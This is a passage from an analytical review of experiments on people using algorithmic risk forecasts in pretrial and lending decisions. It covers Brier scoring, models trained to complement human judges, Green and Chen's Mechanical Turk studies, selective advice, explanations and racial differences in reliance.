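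The Brier-trained model's tiny lead on Brier loss disappeared when Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three times each. The log versions averaged a Brier loss of 0.1651 and the Brier versions 0.1662, with identical average AUCs. The three Brier-trained runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so chance in training affected Brier loss more than the choice between these two rules did. The differences in calibration, information and noise persisted.

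This suggests that switching between log and Brier training would not explain a gap of several hundredths in Brier loss. It does not show that all proper scoring rules are interchangeable. The Beta(8,8) model was 0.008 worse than the Brier-trained one, but this result comes from a single training run, and the Beta(8,8) model also wrote much longer answers. The lead authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the questions, and other researchers would need to try other models and data.

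The study also had no human participants, so it did not measure how well people forecast, with or without assistance. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a less noisy model may suit someone who acts on each forecast directly, while a more informative one may be better for ranking cases. Whether people would do better with one or the other is untested.

### Training on a different outcome

The gap can be much larger when the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters to courts, which may care about crime but have records of arrests. Suppose 40% of the people released in each of two districts commit an offence. If police arrest three quarters of the offenders in the heavily policed district and half in the lightly policed one, the rearrest rates are 30% and 20%.

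An algorithm that correctly estimates the chance of rearrest forecasts 0.3 in one district and 0.2 in the other. An official who correctly estimates the chance of a new offence forecasts 0.4 in both. If researchers score the forecasts against arrests, the official's expected Brier loss is higher by (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.025. If they could score them against offences, the algorithm's loss would be higher by the same amount, so its lead in the arrest data would be due to the use of arrests as the label.

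Officials may also have aims that records of reoffending do not measure. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) note that designers can usually predict only the outcomes in their training data, while judges may want something else. They give the example of judges in Virginia, who were more lenient towards younger defendants. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still choose a short sentence because of his age. A researcher who treats the sentence as a forecast will count this leniency as an error. Similarly, Kleinberg and colleagues' estimate of how far an algorithm could cut crime is based mainly on missed court dates, which may not be what a judge worries about most.

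Some cases have no label. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court, so a bail model can be trained only on people whom judges released. Missing labels were a minor problem in Ge and colleagues' sentencing data, because more than 99% of eligible defendants had left prison early enough for the researchers to see whether they reoffended within three years.

A fair test of forecasting would tell people exactly which recorded outcome to predict, and ask for its probability separately from the decision. A fair test of decisions is harder, because it has to score both the people and the algorithm on what the official is supposed to achieve. That may require another source of data, such as surveys of victims, and an explicit value for aims such as leniency towards the young, which more arrest records would not provide.

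### Training a model for the pair

So far the developers have trained the model as if it worked alone. If a person makes the final decision, the developers could instead train the model to improve that decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that the best model for this purpose can be a less accurate one.

In their setup, a person sees the model's recommendation and its confidence c, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving a case costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a when working alone, the expected payoffs are:

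- Accept: c − β(1 − c)
- Solve: a − β(1 − a) − λ

The person should accept when c ≥ a − λ/(1 + β). Developers then choose the model h that maximises the pair's expected payoff, E[U(m, d)], where m is the choice to accept or solve and d is the final decision. The model's accuracy on cases that the person will solve anyway does not increase this payoff.

Take a person who is always right but finds the work costly, with a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5. Solving a case is worth 0.5, and the person accepts advice at a confidence of 0.75 or more. Here are two invented models on 100 cases, both with accurate confidence figures:

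| Model | Cases the person accepts | Cases the person solves | Model's accuracy | Pair's accuracy | Pair's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 50 at 0.90 | 50 at 0.70 | 80% | 95% | 65 |
| Less accurate | 60 at 0.95 | 40 at 0.50 | 77% | 97% | 74 |

The less accurate model works better with a person because its errors fall on cases the person takes over. This assumes that the person is rational, knows their own accuracy, is equally accurate on every case, and rightly trusts the model's stated confidence.

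The results on real data were much weaker. Bansal and colleagues retrained models on credit, hospital and recidivism data, using the same payoffs and a simulated person. On the recidivism data, retraining a linear model cut its accuracy from 67% to 50%. The expected payoff rose from 0.485 to 0.500, but the payoff from actual right and wrong decisions fell from 0.520 to 0.500. Since the simulated person earns 0.5 by solving every case alone, they seem never to have accepted the retrained model's advice.

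The likely cause is how Bansal and colleagues calculate expected payoff. For an accepted case, their formula uses the probability that the model gave to the true answer. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a set of cases and reports 0.8 for each. The probability it gives to the true answer then averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which makes the calculated payoff 0.36, while the person's real average payoff from accepting is 0.60. Training can therefore raise the calculated payoff by exaggerating the model's confidence, or by making the model so unsure that the person takes over. Bansal and colleagues describe their measure as an incentive for calibrated confidence, but it is not a proper scoring rule, and exaggeration would undermine the trust their argument assumes.

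Assuming a perfect human forecaster is also odd for recidivism. If the person is right 62% of the time, like the average participant in Lin and colleagues' study, the confidence threshold for accepting the model's recommendation drops to 0.37. The confidence behind a yes-or-no recommendation is never below 0.5, so this person should accept every recommendation, which makes the most accurate model the best teammate. Bansal and colleagues' general point, that the most accurate model is not always the best teammate, holds only where the person can add something worth the effort.

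Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, replace the rational person with one whose trust depends on agreement. Their simulated person ignores the model when confident. When unsure, the person follows it with probability r, the share of confident cases in which the model agrees with the person. The error rate on unsure cases is then

r × (model's error rate) + (1 − r) × (person's error rate)

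Suppose the person is wrong on 40% of the cases they are unsure about. A model that errs on 10% of those cases but has r = 0.5 lowers the error rate to 25%, while one that errs on 20% but has r = 0.9 lowers it to 22%. Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one that imitates the person when they are confident and one that is accurate on the remaining cases. In a simulation based on people's accuracy and confidence in classifying images, this improved the combined accuracy of person and model by up to 9% compared with a standard model. But the imitating model would not correct a judge who is confident and wrong.

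### Recommendations designed around the response

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this kind of design on real participants. Their algorithm uses recorded facts X to send a recommendation R = f(X), which can be yes, no or no recommendation. The usual design maximises E[Y(R)], the average outcome if people carry out every recommendation. Theirs maximises

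E[Y(D(R))]

where D(R) is the decision that the person makes after seeing R. Their main behavioural assumption is that advice never pushes people in the opposite direction: a "hire" recommendation may turn a rejection into a hire but never a hire into a rejection. A recommendation then makes a difference only in cases where it changes the decision, so those are the cases it should get right.

In the experiment, 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. They were told which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used the applicant's personality type, A to E. Applicants for engineering jobs were always good hires, while some applicants for sales and communications jobs were good hires and others were not. Either the job or the personality type alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

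The two main algorithms differed only on type E. Of the five type-E applicants, both engineers and one of the other three were good. The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring all five, which is right for three. The "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of its calculation and recommended rejecting all five, which is right for only two. But a participant who hires both engineers regardless of the advice and follows it on the other three gets four right with the complementary algorithm and three with the predictive one.

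Participants made 69.5% of decisions correctly without advice, 76.2% with the predictive algorithm, and 81.6% with the complementary algorithm. The predictive algorithm alone would have reached about 76%, and following the complementary algorithm every time would have given only 72%. The right benchmark is the predictive algorithm alone, because the designers deliberately made the complementary one less accurate. Participants with the complementary algorithm still beat that benchmark by about 5.6 points, so the result is synergy.

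The setting was unusually favourable because the designers knew exactly what private information people had and how it related to the outcome, and the participants had a chart showing the same relationships. A court doesn't know in advance which facts a judge will notice or how reliable they are. Even in this favourable setting, 376 of the 961 people who received advice got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the results for this group were mostly inconclusive.

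For such cases, McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from people's unaided mistakes. If people often reject applicants of a certain type who would have been good, the algorithm recommends hiring that type. The number of mistakes needed to justify a recommendation depends on κ, the assumed ratio of people's willingness to follow advice that corrects a mistake to their willingness to follow advice that creates one. Using the unaided participants' decisions, the method produced the predictive algorithm when κ was moderate and the complementary algorithm when κ was high. Those decisions alone were not enough to determine which value of κ was right. The method is also harder to apply to bail data, because nobody knows which detentions were mistakes.

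### Staying fair when officials follow only some advice

Following advice selectively can also make decisions less fair. Suppose judges give reduced sentences to 60% of the White defendants who would not reoffend and 40% of the Black defendants who would not, a difference of 20 points. An algorithm that recommends leniency for 70% of both groups is fair by itself, but if judges follow it only for White defendants, the difference grows to 30 points. If the algorithm instead recommended leniency for 50% of both groups, following it for either group alone would reduce the difference to 10 points.

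Ge and colleagues turn this into a training objective. Let π(x, a) be the recommended probability of leniency for someone with recorded facts x in group a, where group 1 is currently treated better than group 0. π_H is the judge's unaided policy, L is the prediction loss, and α is the difference between the groups in average leniency towards people who would not reoffend. The developers minimise L(π) subject to

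- α(π) ≤ α(π_H)
- π(x, 0) ≥ π_H(x, 0) for every x
- π(x, 1) ≤ π_H(x, 1) for every x

In the example, this means recommending at least 40% for Black defendants and at most 60% for White defendants, without widening the difference between them. Ge and colleagues prove that such advice can't make decisions less fair than the judge's own, whichever recommendations the judge follows. However, the algorithm can never recommend more leniency for the favoured group than the judge would, even where that would be more accurate. If the judge is already perfectly fair by this measure, the only safe advice is to repeat the judge's own decisions.

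The guarantee covers judges who follow advice at random or give it partial weight. But it assumes that judges who ignore a recommendation decide as they would have without it, and that whether a judge follows a recommendation depends only on recorded facts, group and chance. It therefore does not cover a judge who overrides the algorithm because of private information.

Ge and colleagues simulated several policies for 170 Virginia judges, using estimates of how each judge sentenced before the state introduced a risk tool and how each responded to the tool afterwards. An algorithm trained only for accuracy made decisions less fair for 54% of judges. One trained to be fair when considered on its own made decisions less fair for 14% of judges and less accurate for 27%. The robust policy made decisions slightly less fair for only two judges. No judge saw these recommendations, and the simulated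 gains in accuracy assume that judges would have responded to them as they did to the original tool.

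## Experiments in which people saw the algorithm's forecast

Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then at Harvard, measured how much weight real people give to a forecast, which simulated judges cannot show, in two experiments published in 2019. They told participants which outcome to predict, asked for a probability, paid them according to the same score used to evaluate their predictions, and tested them on cases that had not been used to fit the algorithm. This design meets most of the conditions for a fair test of forecasting, although most participants had not practiced on cases with known outcomes.

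### The first experiment

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen built a risk algorithm from US Department of Justice records of 47,141 felony defendants released before trial in large American counties. Of these, 29.8% committed a "violation", meaning they missed a court date, were arrested again, or both. The algorithm used five facts: age, type of offence, previous missed court dates, and the numbers of prior arrests and convictions. Its AUC on new cases was 0.67, similar to that of COMPAS and the PSA.

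In June 2018, 554 workers on Mechanical Turk each read short profiles of 25 defendants from a sample of 500 and estimated each defendant's chance of a violation in steps of 10%. The profiles contained the five facts the algorithm used, plus race and sex. 250 workers saw only the profiles, and the other 304 also saw the algorithm's forecast, rounded to the nearest 10%. Everyone earned $2 plus up to $2 more according to their Brier reward. Green and Chen told workers that honest forecasts would pay best, and excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts to pass a comprehension test.

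| Forecaster | Average Brier reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Assisted people | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Algorithm | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the algorithm's forecast improved people's own forecasts, so there was augmentation. It closed about 59% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, leaving a gap of 0.021. With thousands of forecasts in each group, any of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance.

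The false positive rates, which use a threshold of 50%, are harder to interpret. The algorithm's forecasts ranged only from 10% to 60%, and a forecaster who seldom goes above 50% will produce few false positives. Someone who answered 40% for every defendant would have a false positive rate of zero but would miss every violation.

Green and Chen also measured reliance, the weight that people gave to the algorithm's forecast. For each defendant they calculated

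reliance = (assisted average − unaided average) / (algorithm's forecast − unaided average)

A value of 0 means assisted people made the same forecasts as unaided people, and 1 means they made the same forecasts as the algorithm. The average was 0.61, so participants gave the algorithm somewhat more weight than their own judgement. Their forecast equalled the algorithm's in 40.8% of cases, was higher in 26.9% and was lower in 32.3%.

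In the exit survey, 156 participants described how they had used the algorithm's forecast. About half (79) started from it and adjusted, while 58 made up their own minds first and then took it into account. Both groups had an average reward of 0.79. The ten who said they always copied the algorithm averaged 0.81, and the nine who said they ignored it averaged 0.77. These last two groups are very small, but the copiers' result is expected, since anyone who copies every forecast will perform as well as the algorithm.

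### How many people beat the algorithm

Over their 25 cases, 72 of the 304 assisted participants (23.7%) had a higher average reward than the algorithm, 37 (12.2%) tied with it and 195 (64.1%) did worse. Over so few cases, many participants could beat the algorithm by luck, so this result alone does not show that the 72 were good at spotting its mistakes.

Suppose every defendant's true risk is 30%, the algorithm predicts 30% for each, and a participant always answers 40%. The participant scores 0.13 higher than the algorithm on each defendant who violates and 0.07 lower on each one who does not, which averages to 0.01 lower per case. But the participant finishes ahead if nine or more of the 25 defendants violate, which happens 32% of the time.

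The average participant lost about twice as much, 0.021 per case. If every participant had departed from a well-calibrated algorithm at random, by enough to produce that loss, their average difference from the algorithm over 25 cases would have had a standard deviation of about 0.025, slightly more than the loss itself. Roughly one participant in five would then have beaten the algorithm by luck. The actual share who beat it was a little under one in four.

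Luck could therefore explain why most of the winners beat the algorithm. Differences in how much participants changed its forecasts could explain the rest, because small changes give a better chance of narrowly beating the algorithm than large ones. A few participants may still have been skilled. To find them, researchers would have to give the winners a second batch of cases and see whether they won again.

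### Six ways to present the forecast

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested whether presenting the forecast differently would close the gap between people and the algorithm. In March 2019 they had 1,156 workers forecast pretrial violations and 732 forecast loan defaults. The new pretrial algorithm used the same five facts as before and had an average AUC of 0.66. The loan algorithm used seven facts, including income, credit score and interest rate, from 206,913 loans issued in 2015 by the online lender Lending Club. Its average AUC was 0.71.

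Each worker judged 40 cases from a sample of 300 and again earned a bonus based on Brier reward. Green and Chen randomly assigned workers to one of six conditions:

- No forecast: the worker saw only the profile.
- Plain forecast: the worker saw the profile and the algorithm's number.
- Preselected forecast: the form already had the algorithm's number filled in, and the worker could change it. Some agencies work in a similar way, treating the tool's output as the default and requiring staff to justify an override.
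- Forecast first, then revise: the worker answered from the profile alone, then saw the algorithm's number and answered again.
- Explanation: the worker saw the number and a list of the facts that had pushed it notably up or down.
- Outcome feedback: the worker saw the number and, after answering, learned what had actually happened in that case.

They summarised each condition by its gain:

gain = (S_t − S_B) / (S_R − S_B)

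S_t is the average reward of people in the condition, S_B is the average reward of people who saw no forecast, and S_R is the algorithm's average reward. A gain of 0 means the forecast did not help, and a gain of 1 means people matched the algorithm.

| Condition | Pretrial reward | Pretrial gain | Loan reward | Loan gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Plain forecast | 0.774 | 0.46 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
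| Forecast first, then revise | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.82 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.751 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

(The rounded loan scores would give a gain of 0.85 for forecasting first, slightly above the 0.82 that Green and Chen report.)

People did about as well with the preselected forecast or the explanation as with the plain forecast. Green and Chen plot these two results without giving the scores, but the overall averages and group sizes imply that the two conditions together averaged about 0.777 for pretrial cases and 0.800 for loans. People did not match the algorithm under any condition in either setting.

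People came closest to matching the algorithm when they made their own forecast first and revised it after seeing the algorithm's. This closed 60% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm on pretrial cases, and 82% on loans. Its advantage over simply showing people the forecast was small, about 0.01 in each setting, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.019. Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for comparing four alternatives with that baseline. The stronger evidence is that the conditions ranked in much the same order in both settings.

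This group's first answers, given before they saw the algorithm's forecast for the case, already showed most of their advantage over unaided people. Those first answers averaged 0.772 on pretrial cases, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a forecast, and revising them added 0.010. On loans, the first answers averaged 0.799, compared with 0.757, and revising them added 0.014. Green and Chen conclude that the algorithm's earlier forecasts had taught participants to forecast better themselves. On loans, participants improved sharply after the first case, which suggests that they quickly learned something simple, such as the usual range of the numbers.

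### Why outcome feedback lowered scores

Giving participants feedback on real outcomes nearly eliminated the algorithm's benefit on pretrial cases. These participants matched the algorithm's number in 42.9% of their first pretrial forecasts, but the rate fell right after that, to about 26% over the next 39. Their forecasts also became more extreme. After the first case, answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common on pretrial cases and 2.8 times as common on loans.

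The likely reason is that the alert after each case said only whether the defendant had violated, which made 0% or 100% look like the answer participants should have given. But for a defendant whose true risk is 30%, the expected reward is 0.79 for answering 30% and 0.70 for answering 0%. Someone who answers 0% will still appear exactly right seven times out of ten, and may be encouraged to keep doing so.

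In Lin and colleagues' study, by contrast, feedback greatly improved people's accuracy on violent arrests. They measured accuracy at a threshold of 50%, so moving a forecast from 20% to 0% did not change a participant's score. Their participants also badly overestimated a rare outcome at first, an error that even yes-or-no results can correct. Green and Chen's participants already had the algorithm's forecasts to show them the general level of risk, so they had less to learn from outcomes, and imitating those outcomes could do more harm to their predictions. Feedback on groups of cases, such as "six of the last 20 defendants at 30% violated", might improve calibration more, but it was not tested in either experiment.

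### What always answering 30% would earn

A simple benchmark puts these scores in perspective. Someone who ignores the profiles and answers 30% every time loses 0.49 on each bad outcome and 0.09 on each good one. If b is the share of cases that end badly, the average reward is

1 − [0.49b + 0.09(1 − b)] = 0.91 − 0.4b

The share was 29.8% in the first experiment's sample, 32.3% in the second experiment's pretrial sample and 26.0% in its loan sample. Always answering 30% would earn about 0.791, 0.781 and 0.806, respectively. Someone could choose 30% without knowing the outcomes in these samples, because the rates in the full datasets (29.8% for pretrial violations and 25.9% for loan defaults) also round to 30% to the nearest 10 percentage points. The next table shows how far each group's reward was above or below this benchmark.

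| Condition | First experiment | Second experiment, pretrial | Second experiment, loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | −0.035 | −0.031 | −0.049 |
| Plain forecast | −0.005 | −0.007 | −0.004 |
| Preselected forecast and explanation, combined | not tested | about −0.004 | about −0.006 |
| Forecast first, then revise | not tested | +0.001 | +0.007 |
| Outcome feedback | not tested | −0.030 | −0.027 |
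| Algorithm alone | +0.016 | +0.022 | +0.017 |

Only people who forecast first and then revised did better than the constant answer. Their lead on pretrial cases is too small to be meaningful, especially since each person saw a random 40 of the 300 defendants. People who saw the plain forecast did slightly worse than the constant answer in all three comparisons.

Unaided people did far worse. Their rewards of 0.750 to 0.757 are about what they would have earned by answering 50% every time (0.75). They may still have learned something from the profiles. Like the person in the example of 20 defendants, they may have ranked cases well but given numbers that were too extreme, so we can't tell from the average reward how much resolution they had.

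The algorithm was only modestly informative, reducing Brier loss by 8% to 10% compared with forecasting the exact base rate for everyone. The gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between participants and the algorithm is small on a scale from 0 to 1. But when participants saw the plain forecast, the gap was larger than the algorithm's entire advantage over the base rate, so by this measure they lost all the benefit of its ability to distinguish between cases.

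Some of the improvement from assistance may therefore have little to do with individual cases. A participant who notices that most of the algorithm's forecasts are around 30%, and stops giving answers such as 80%, will score much better without learning which defendants are risky. Future experiments could measure this effect separately by telling one group only the base rate. If that group did as well as people who saw the forecasts, the individual forecasts would have added nothing.

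Giving the same answer for every defendant can outperform algorithms as well as people. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) calculates that recommending release for every defendant in a Kentucky dataset would be 85% accurate, far better than the PSA. Like any accuracy figure, this one does not weigh the harm of a missed court date against that of a needless detention. A constant answer is a useful check on a score, but it could not replace a forecast because it does not help a judge decide whom to release.

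### Showing the forecast only when it might help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reran two of these conditions on the same 300 defendants, with new workers who each judged 50. Unaided people averaged 0.719, people who made a forecast and then revised it after seeing the algorithm's averaged 0.770, and the algorithm scored about 0.80. The human scores were lower than in 2019, but revision again closed about 61% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm.

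In a reanalysis of the 2019 data, participants who forecast before seeing the algorithm's number were closer to the outcome than the algorithm in 36% of cases and equally close in another 30%. The algorithm was closer in the remaining 34%. Since participants still had the lower average reward, their bad misses must have been worse than the algorithm's. When their first forecast was closer than the algorithm's, seeing the algorithm's number led them to a worse final forecast 32% of the time.

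Noti and Chen therefore built a second model to decide when to show the forecast. It used the defendant's profile, the algorithm's forecast and the person's first answer to estimate whether the algorithm was likely to be closer to the outcome than the person. They trained it on the forecasts of the 250 unaided participants in Green and Chen's first experiment. In the new experiment, the model showed the forecast in 37% of cases, and its decision to show or withhold the forecast was correct 74% of the time.

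People with this selective advice scored 0.781, compared with 0.770 for those who always saw the forecast and 0.755 for those who saw it at random times. They also relied on the forecast much more when it appeared, with an average reliance of 0.81, compared with 0.32 for people who saw every forecast. Noti and Chen found some evidence that scarcity itself increased reliance, because people in the random group who happened to see fewer forecasts relied on them more.

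Noti and Chen describe this performance as "on par" with the algorithm, but the claim depends on combining two scores. On Brier reward, a gap of 0.020 remained, and 0.781 is again what always answering 30% would get on these defendants. On a linear score, which is one minus the absolute error, people with selective advice scored 0.622 and the algorithm about 0.60. But the linear score is not a proper scoring rule. Because 32.3% of defendants violated, someone who answered 0% every time would score about 0.68, higher than both. People did better with selective advice than with constant advice on both scores, but the linear result is weak evidence that they matched the algorithm.

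### Judging the algorithm's accuracy

Officials are supposed to notice when an algorithm is unreliable, so Green and Chen also asked participants how accurate they thought it was. In the first experiment, these ratings had no significant relationship with the algorithm's average reward on the cases each participant saw, an average that ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. In the second, none of the five conditions with a forecast produced the desired positive relationship in either setting. In three of the ten comparisons, people gave the algorithm higher ratings when it had done worse.

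Participants also judged their own performance poorly. In the first experiment, those who were more confident did slightly worse. In the second, confidence was unrelated to performance in most conditions, and more confident participants did worse in two of the loan conditions. However, participants had a fair idea of how much the algorithm had influenced them.

Green and Chen take the results as a warning against assuming that people can oversee such tools. The results on confidence support that warning, but the test of whether people could judge the algorithm was almost impossible to pass. Everyone in a given setting saw forecasts from the same algorithm, which did better for some participants than for others mainly because they happened to get different defendants. Only participants in the feedback condition learned any outcomes. The others could at most have guessed that the algorithm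 would score better on a batch of mostly low-risk cases.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, state the general principle that researchers can attribute a poor result to bias only if an ideally rational person could have worked out the best answer from the information participants had. Participants must therefore know how their answers will be scored and have enough information to judge how the forecast relates to the outcome. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, only ten met this standard in at least one condition.

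By this standard, Green and Chen's explanation of the scoring is a strength. Their participants knew what they were aiming for, so the gap in Brier reward is meaningful. The finding that people did not rely more on the algorithm's better forecasts is much less meaningful, because Green and Chen measured the quality of each forecast by its score once the outcome was known. A 30% forecast earns 0.91 if the defendant appears and stays out of trouble and 0.51 if not, and a participant with no other facts cannot tell which will happen.

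The feedback condition was the fairest test because participants could compare forecasts with outcomes as they went along. They still could not judge the algorithm's accuracy, but even a careful statistician would have had trouble doing so from 40 cases with forecasts that seldom came near 0% or 100%.

### Racial differences in how people used the forecast

The profiles gave each defendant's race, which the algorithm did not use. In the first experiment, when the algorithm's forecast was below the unaided average, participants relied on it about equally for Black and White defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it was above that average, they relied on it more for Black defendants (0.68) than for White ones (0.54), so it raised participants' forecasts by an average of 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 points for White defendants. Green and Chen call such patterns "disparate interactions"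 and describe this one as a 20% larger increase for Black defendants, which is a difference of only 1.3 points.

Participants also departed from the algorithm's forecasts differently by race. Their forecasts were higher than the algorithm's for 30.0% of Black defendants and lower for 29.2%. For White defendants, they were higher for 22.0% and lower for 37.2%. On average, participants added 2.4 points for Black defendants and subtracted 0.2 points for White defendants. The algorithm was well calibrated for both groups, so the outcomes did not generally justify this difference.

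Much of this second difference may come from counting the same facts twice. Participants tended to raise the forecast for defendants with more prior arrests and convictions, although the algorithm had already taken these into account. Black defendants in the sample had an average of 4.2 prior arrests, compared with 2.4 for White defendants. Once Green and Chen controlled for such facts, race had no separate significant effect on whether participants raised or lowered the forecast. The result is still a harsher forecast for Black defendants, but telling people which facts the algorithm has already counted might help more than telling them to ignore race.

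The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, but its size varied widely between conditions. When people saw the plain forecast and it was above the unaided average, their reliance was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for White defendants. Among people who made their own forecast first and then revised it, the difference was 0.07. Part of this improvement may come from the method of measurement, because Green and Chen measured these people's reliance from their own first answers, so any racial difference already in those answers would not count. But the racial difference in average deviation, which does not depend on the first answer, was also smaller among these people, at 0.6 points compared with 2.3 points with the plain forecast. With outcome feedback, it was 4.1 points.

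The evidence from later experiments is mixed. When Noti and Chen repeated the forecast-first condition, they again found a racial difference in reliance but not in deviation. With selective advice, the difference in reliance disappeared. They also combined the racial differences in false positive and false negative rates into a single figure, which was largest for the algorithm's own forecasts, even though the algorithm had no access to race. So a person who copied the algorithm exactly would have shown no disparate interaction but a larger racial difference in errors than the participants did.

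### A later experiment on explanations

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested four kinds of explanation on 559 Mechanical Turk workers. They used the Broward County data behind the dispute over COMPAS and fitted their own algorithm, with an AUC of 0.68. Each worker rated 30 defendants from 0 to 10. One group saw only the profile and another also saw the algorithm's score. The other four groups saw the score with one of these explanations:

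- three examples of changes to the profile, such as fewer prior convictions, that would have moved the defendant between high and low risk;
- similar examples that changed only age, number of prior convictions and seriousness of the charge;
- a full list of the facts that raised or lowered the score;
- only the most important fact in each direction.

The algorithm's average Brier reward was 0.80. People who saw the plain score averaged 0.76, and the four groups with explanations averaged between 0.74 and 0.76. All five groups did better than unaided people and worse than the algorithm, and no explanation significantly improved on the plain score. This agrees with Green and Chen's result for their explanation condition. The assisted groups still achieved little in absolute terms, since answering 5 out of 10 every time would earn 0.75.

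The first kind of explanation did help people on cases where the algorithm's high or low rating turned out to be wrong, but the group's overall average was no better than with the plain score. Ibrahim and colleagues could identify those cases only after the fact, and anything that makes people depart further from an algorithm will tend to help where it was wrong and hurt where it was right.

The racial pattern was the reverse of the one in 2019. In every group that saw a score, participants lowered it more for Black defendants than for White ones, by between 0.15 and 0.59 points on the ten-point scale. Some said in the survey that they had corrected for bias they expected in the algorithm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that greater public awareness of algorithmic bias may explain the reversal, but the data and the task also differed, so it may not reflect a change in attitudes. A racial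 difference measured in one group of workers in 2018 or 2019 is a poor basis for predicting the size, or even the direction, of the difference elsewhere.

The wording of the task is also a problem. Participants rated how likely each defendant was to commit another crime "before trial", but the Broward County data follow people for about two years. Participants who took the question literally would give estimates that were too low for the recorded outcome. This would put them at a disadvantage against an algorithm fitted to that outcome, though it would not affect the comparison between explanations.

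### What the participants did not have

All these participants were online workers whose forecasts had no consequences for anyone. Judges and loan officers have more experience, which could narrow the gap if they forecast better or widen it if they are less willing to take advice. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. The sessions were also short, about 20 minutes on average in the first experiment, so they cannot show how people use a tool after months of working with it. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a short summary of both experiments, Green and Chen (2020) say that such studies are no substitute for evaluations in real settings.

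A more basic limit is that participants had almost no information the algorithm lacked. In the loan cases, they saw the same seven facts as the algorithm. In the pretrial cases, they saw what the algorithm saw plus the defendant's race and sex, but they could not watch the defendant speak, question a lawyer or read a police report. By Recht's argument, a person with the same record as a well-fitted algorithm cannot expect to beat it, so these experiments left almost no room for synergy.

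The selection of cases reduced that room further. To protect defendants' privacy, Green and Chen used only those whose displayed facts matched those of at least two other people in the full dataset. This removed defendants with unusual records, who are among those for whom a general rule is most likely to fail. The sample also included only defendants whom a court had already decided to release. The experiments therefore measure how well people use a forecast for fairly ordinary cases when they know little that the algorithm does not. The profiles contained nothing like the new information a judge might hear in court, such as that a defendant has just lost his home.

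## Why deviating from the algorithm usually costs accuracy

In the first of the 2019 experiments, participants had almost no information that the algorithm had not already used, yet they changed its forecast in about six in ten cases. Simple algebra shows how such changes affect the Brier loss and how good a reason a person needs to justify one.

### What a deviation costs and what it can gain

Let r be the algorithm's forecast, y the outcome (1 if the case ends badly, 0 if it does not) and d the person's deviation, so that the person's forecast is r + d. The difference between the person's loss and the algorithm's loss on that case is

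(r + d − y)² − (r − y)² = d² − 2d(y − r)

Averaging over all cases gives

change in Brier loss = average of d² − 2 × average of d(y − r)

This change is the gap in Brier reward, so a positive figure means that the person did worse than the algorithm.

The first term is the average squared deviation, so every deviation adds to it, whichever direction it takes. In the second term, y − r is the algorithm's error, positive when the case ends badly and negative when it does not. The product d(y − r) is positive when the person moved the forecast towards what happened. Deviations therefore reduce the loss only if they track the algorithm's errors closely enough for twice the average product to exceed the average squared deviation.

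If a person moves the forecast for a group of similar defendants from r to r + d, and a share q of the group has the bad outcome, the average change in loss is d² − 2d(q − r). The best deviation is q − r, which lowers the loss by (q − r)². A deviation in the right direction lowers the loss as long as it is less than twice that size. If the algorithm gives 0.3 and the true rate is 0.4, moving to 0.4 is best, moving to 0.5 makes no difference, and moving to 0.6 is worse than staying at 0.3, even though the person was right that the algorithm's number was too low.

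McLaughlin and Spiess similarly split the average outcome of yes-or-no decisions into two parts: the average outcome if people followed every recommendation, and the gain or loss from the cases in which they deviate.

### When the person has only the recorded data

Suppose the algorithm gives the true probability for each set of recorded facts, and the person has only those facts. Among defendants with a forecast of 0.3, 30% have a bad outcome, an error of +0.7, and 70% do not, an error of −0.3, so the errors average to zero. The person can't tell in advance which defendants will have a bad outcome, so can't raise the forecast for them and lower it for the others. The second term is therefore zero in expectation, and the loss rises by the average of d².

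The same holds whether the person deviates at random, always upwards, or according to some theory about the recorded facts. This is Recht's argument about averages, applied to changes in a forecast. In a small sample, the second term can still come out in the person's favour by luck.

Real algorithms do not give exactly the true probability. Even a well-calibrated one may give 0.3 to a group of defendants in which some records have a true rate of 0.2 and others 0.4. A person with the same data could reduce the expected squared error by 0.01 on each of these records by correcting the estimate, but would have to know which estimates are wrong and in which direction.

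### What a gap of 0.021 amounts to

If the deviations in the first experiment carried no information, the gap of 0.021 equals the average squared deviation. The typical deviation would then be √0.021, or about 0.145, as a root mean square, which gives large deviations extra weight. Participants left about 41% of the forecasts unchanged, so the typical change to the rest would be about 0.19, or nearly two steps on a scale with steps of 0.1.

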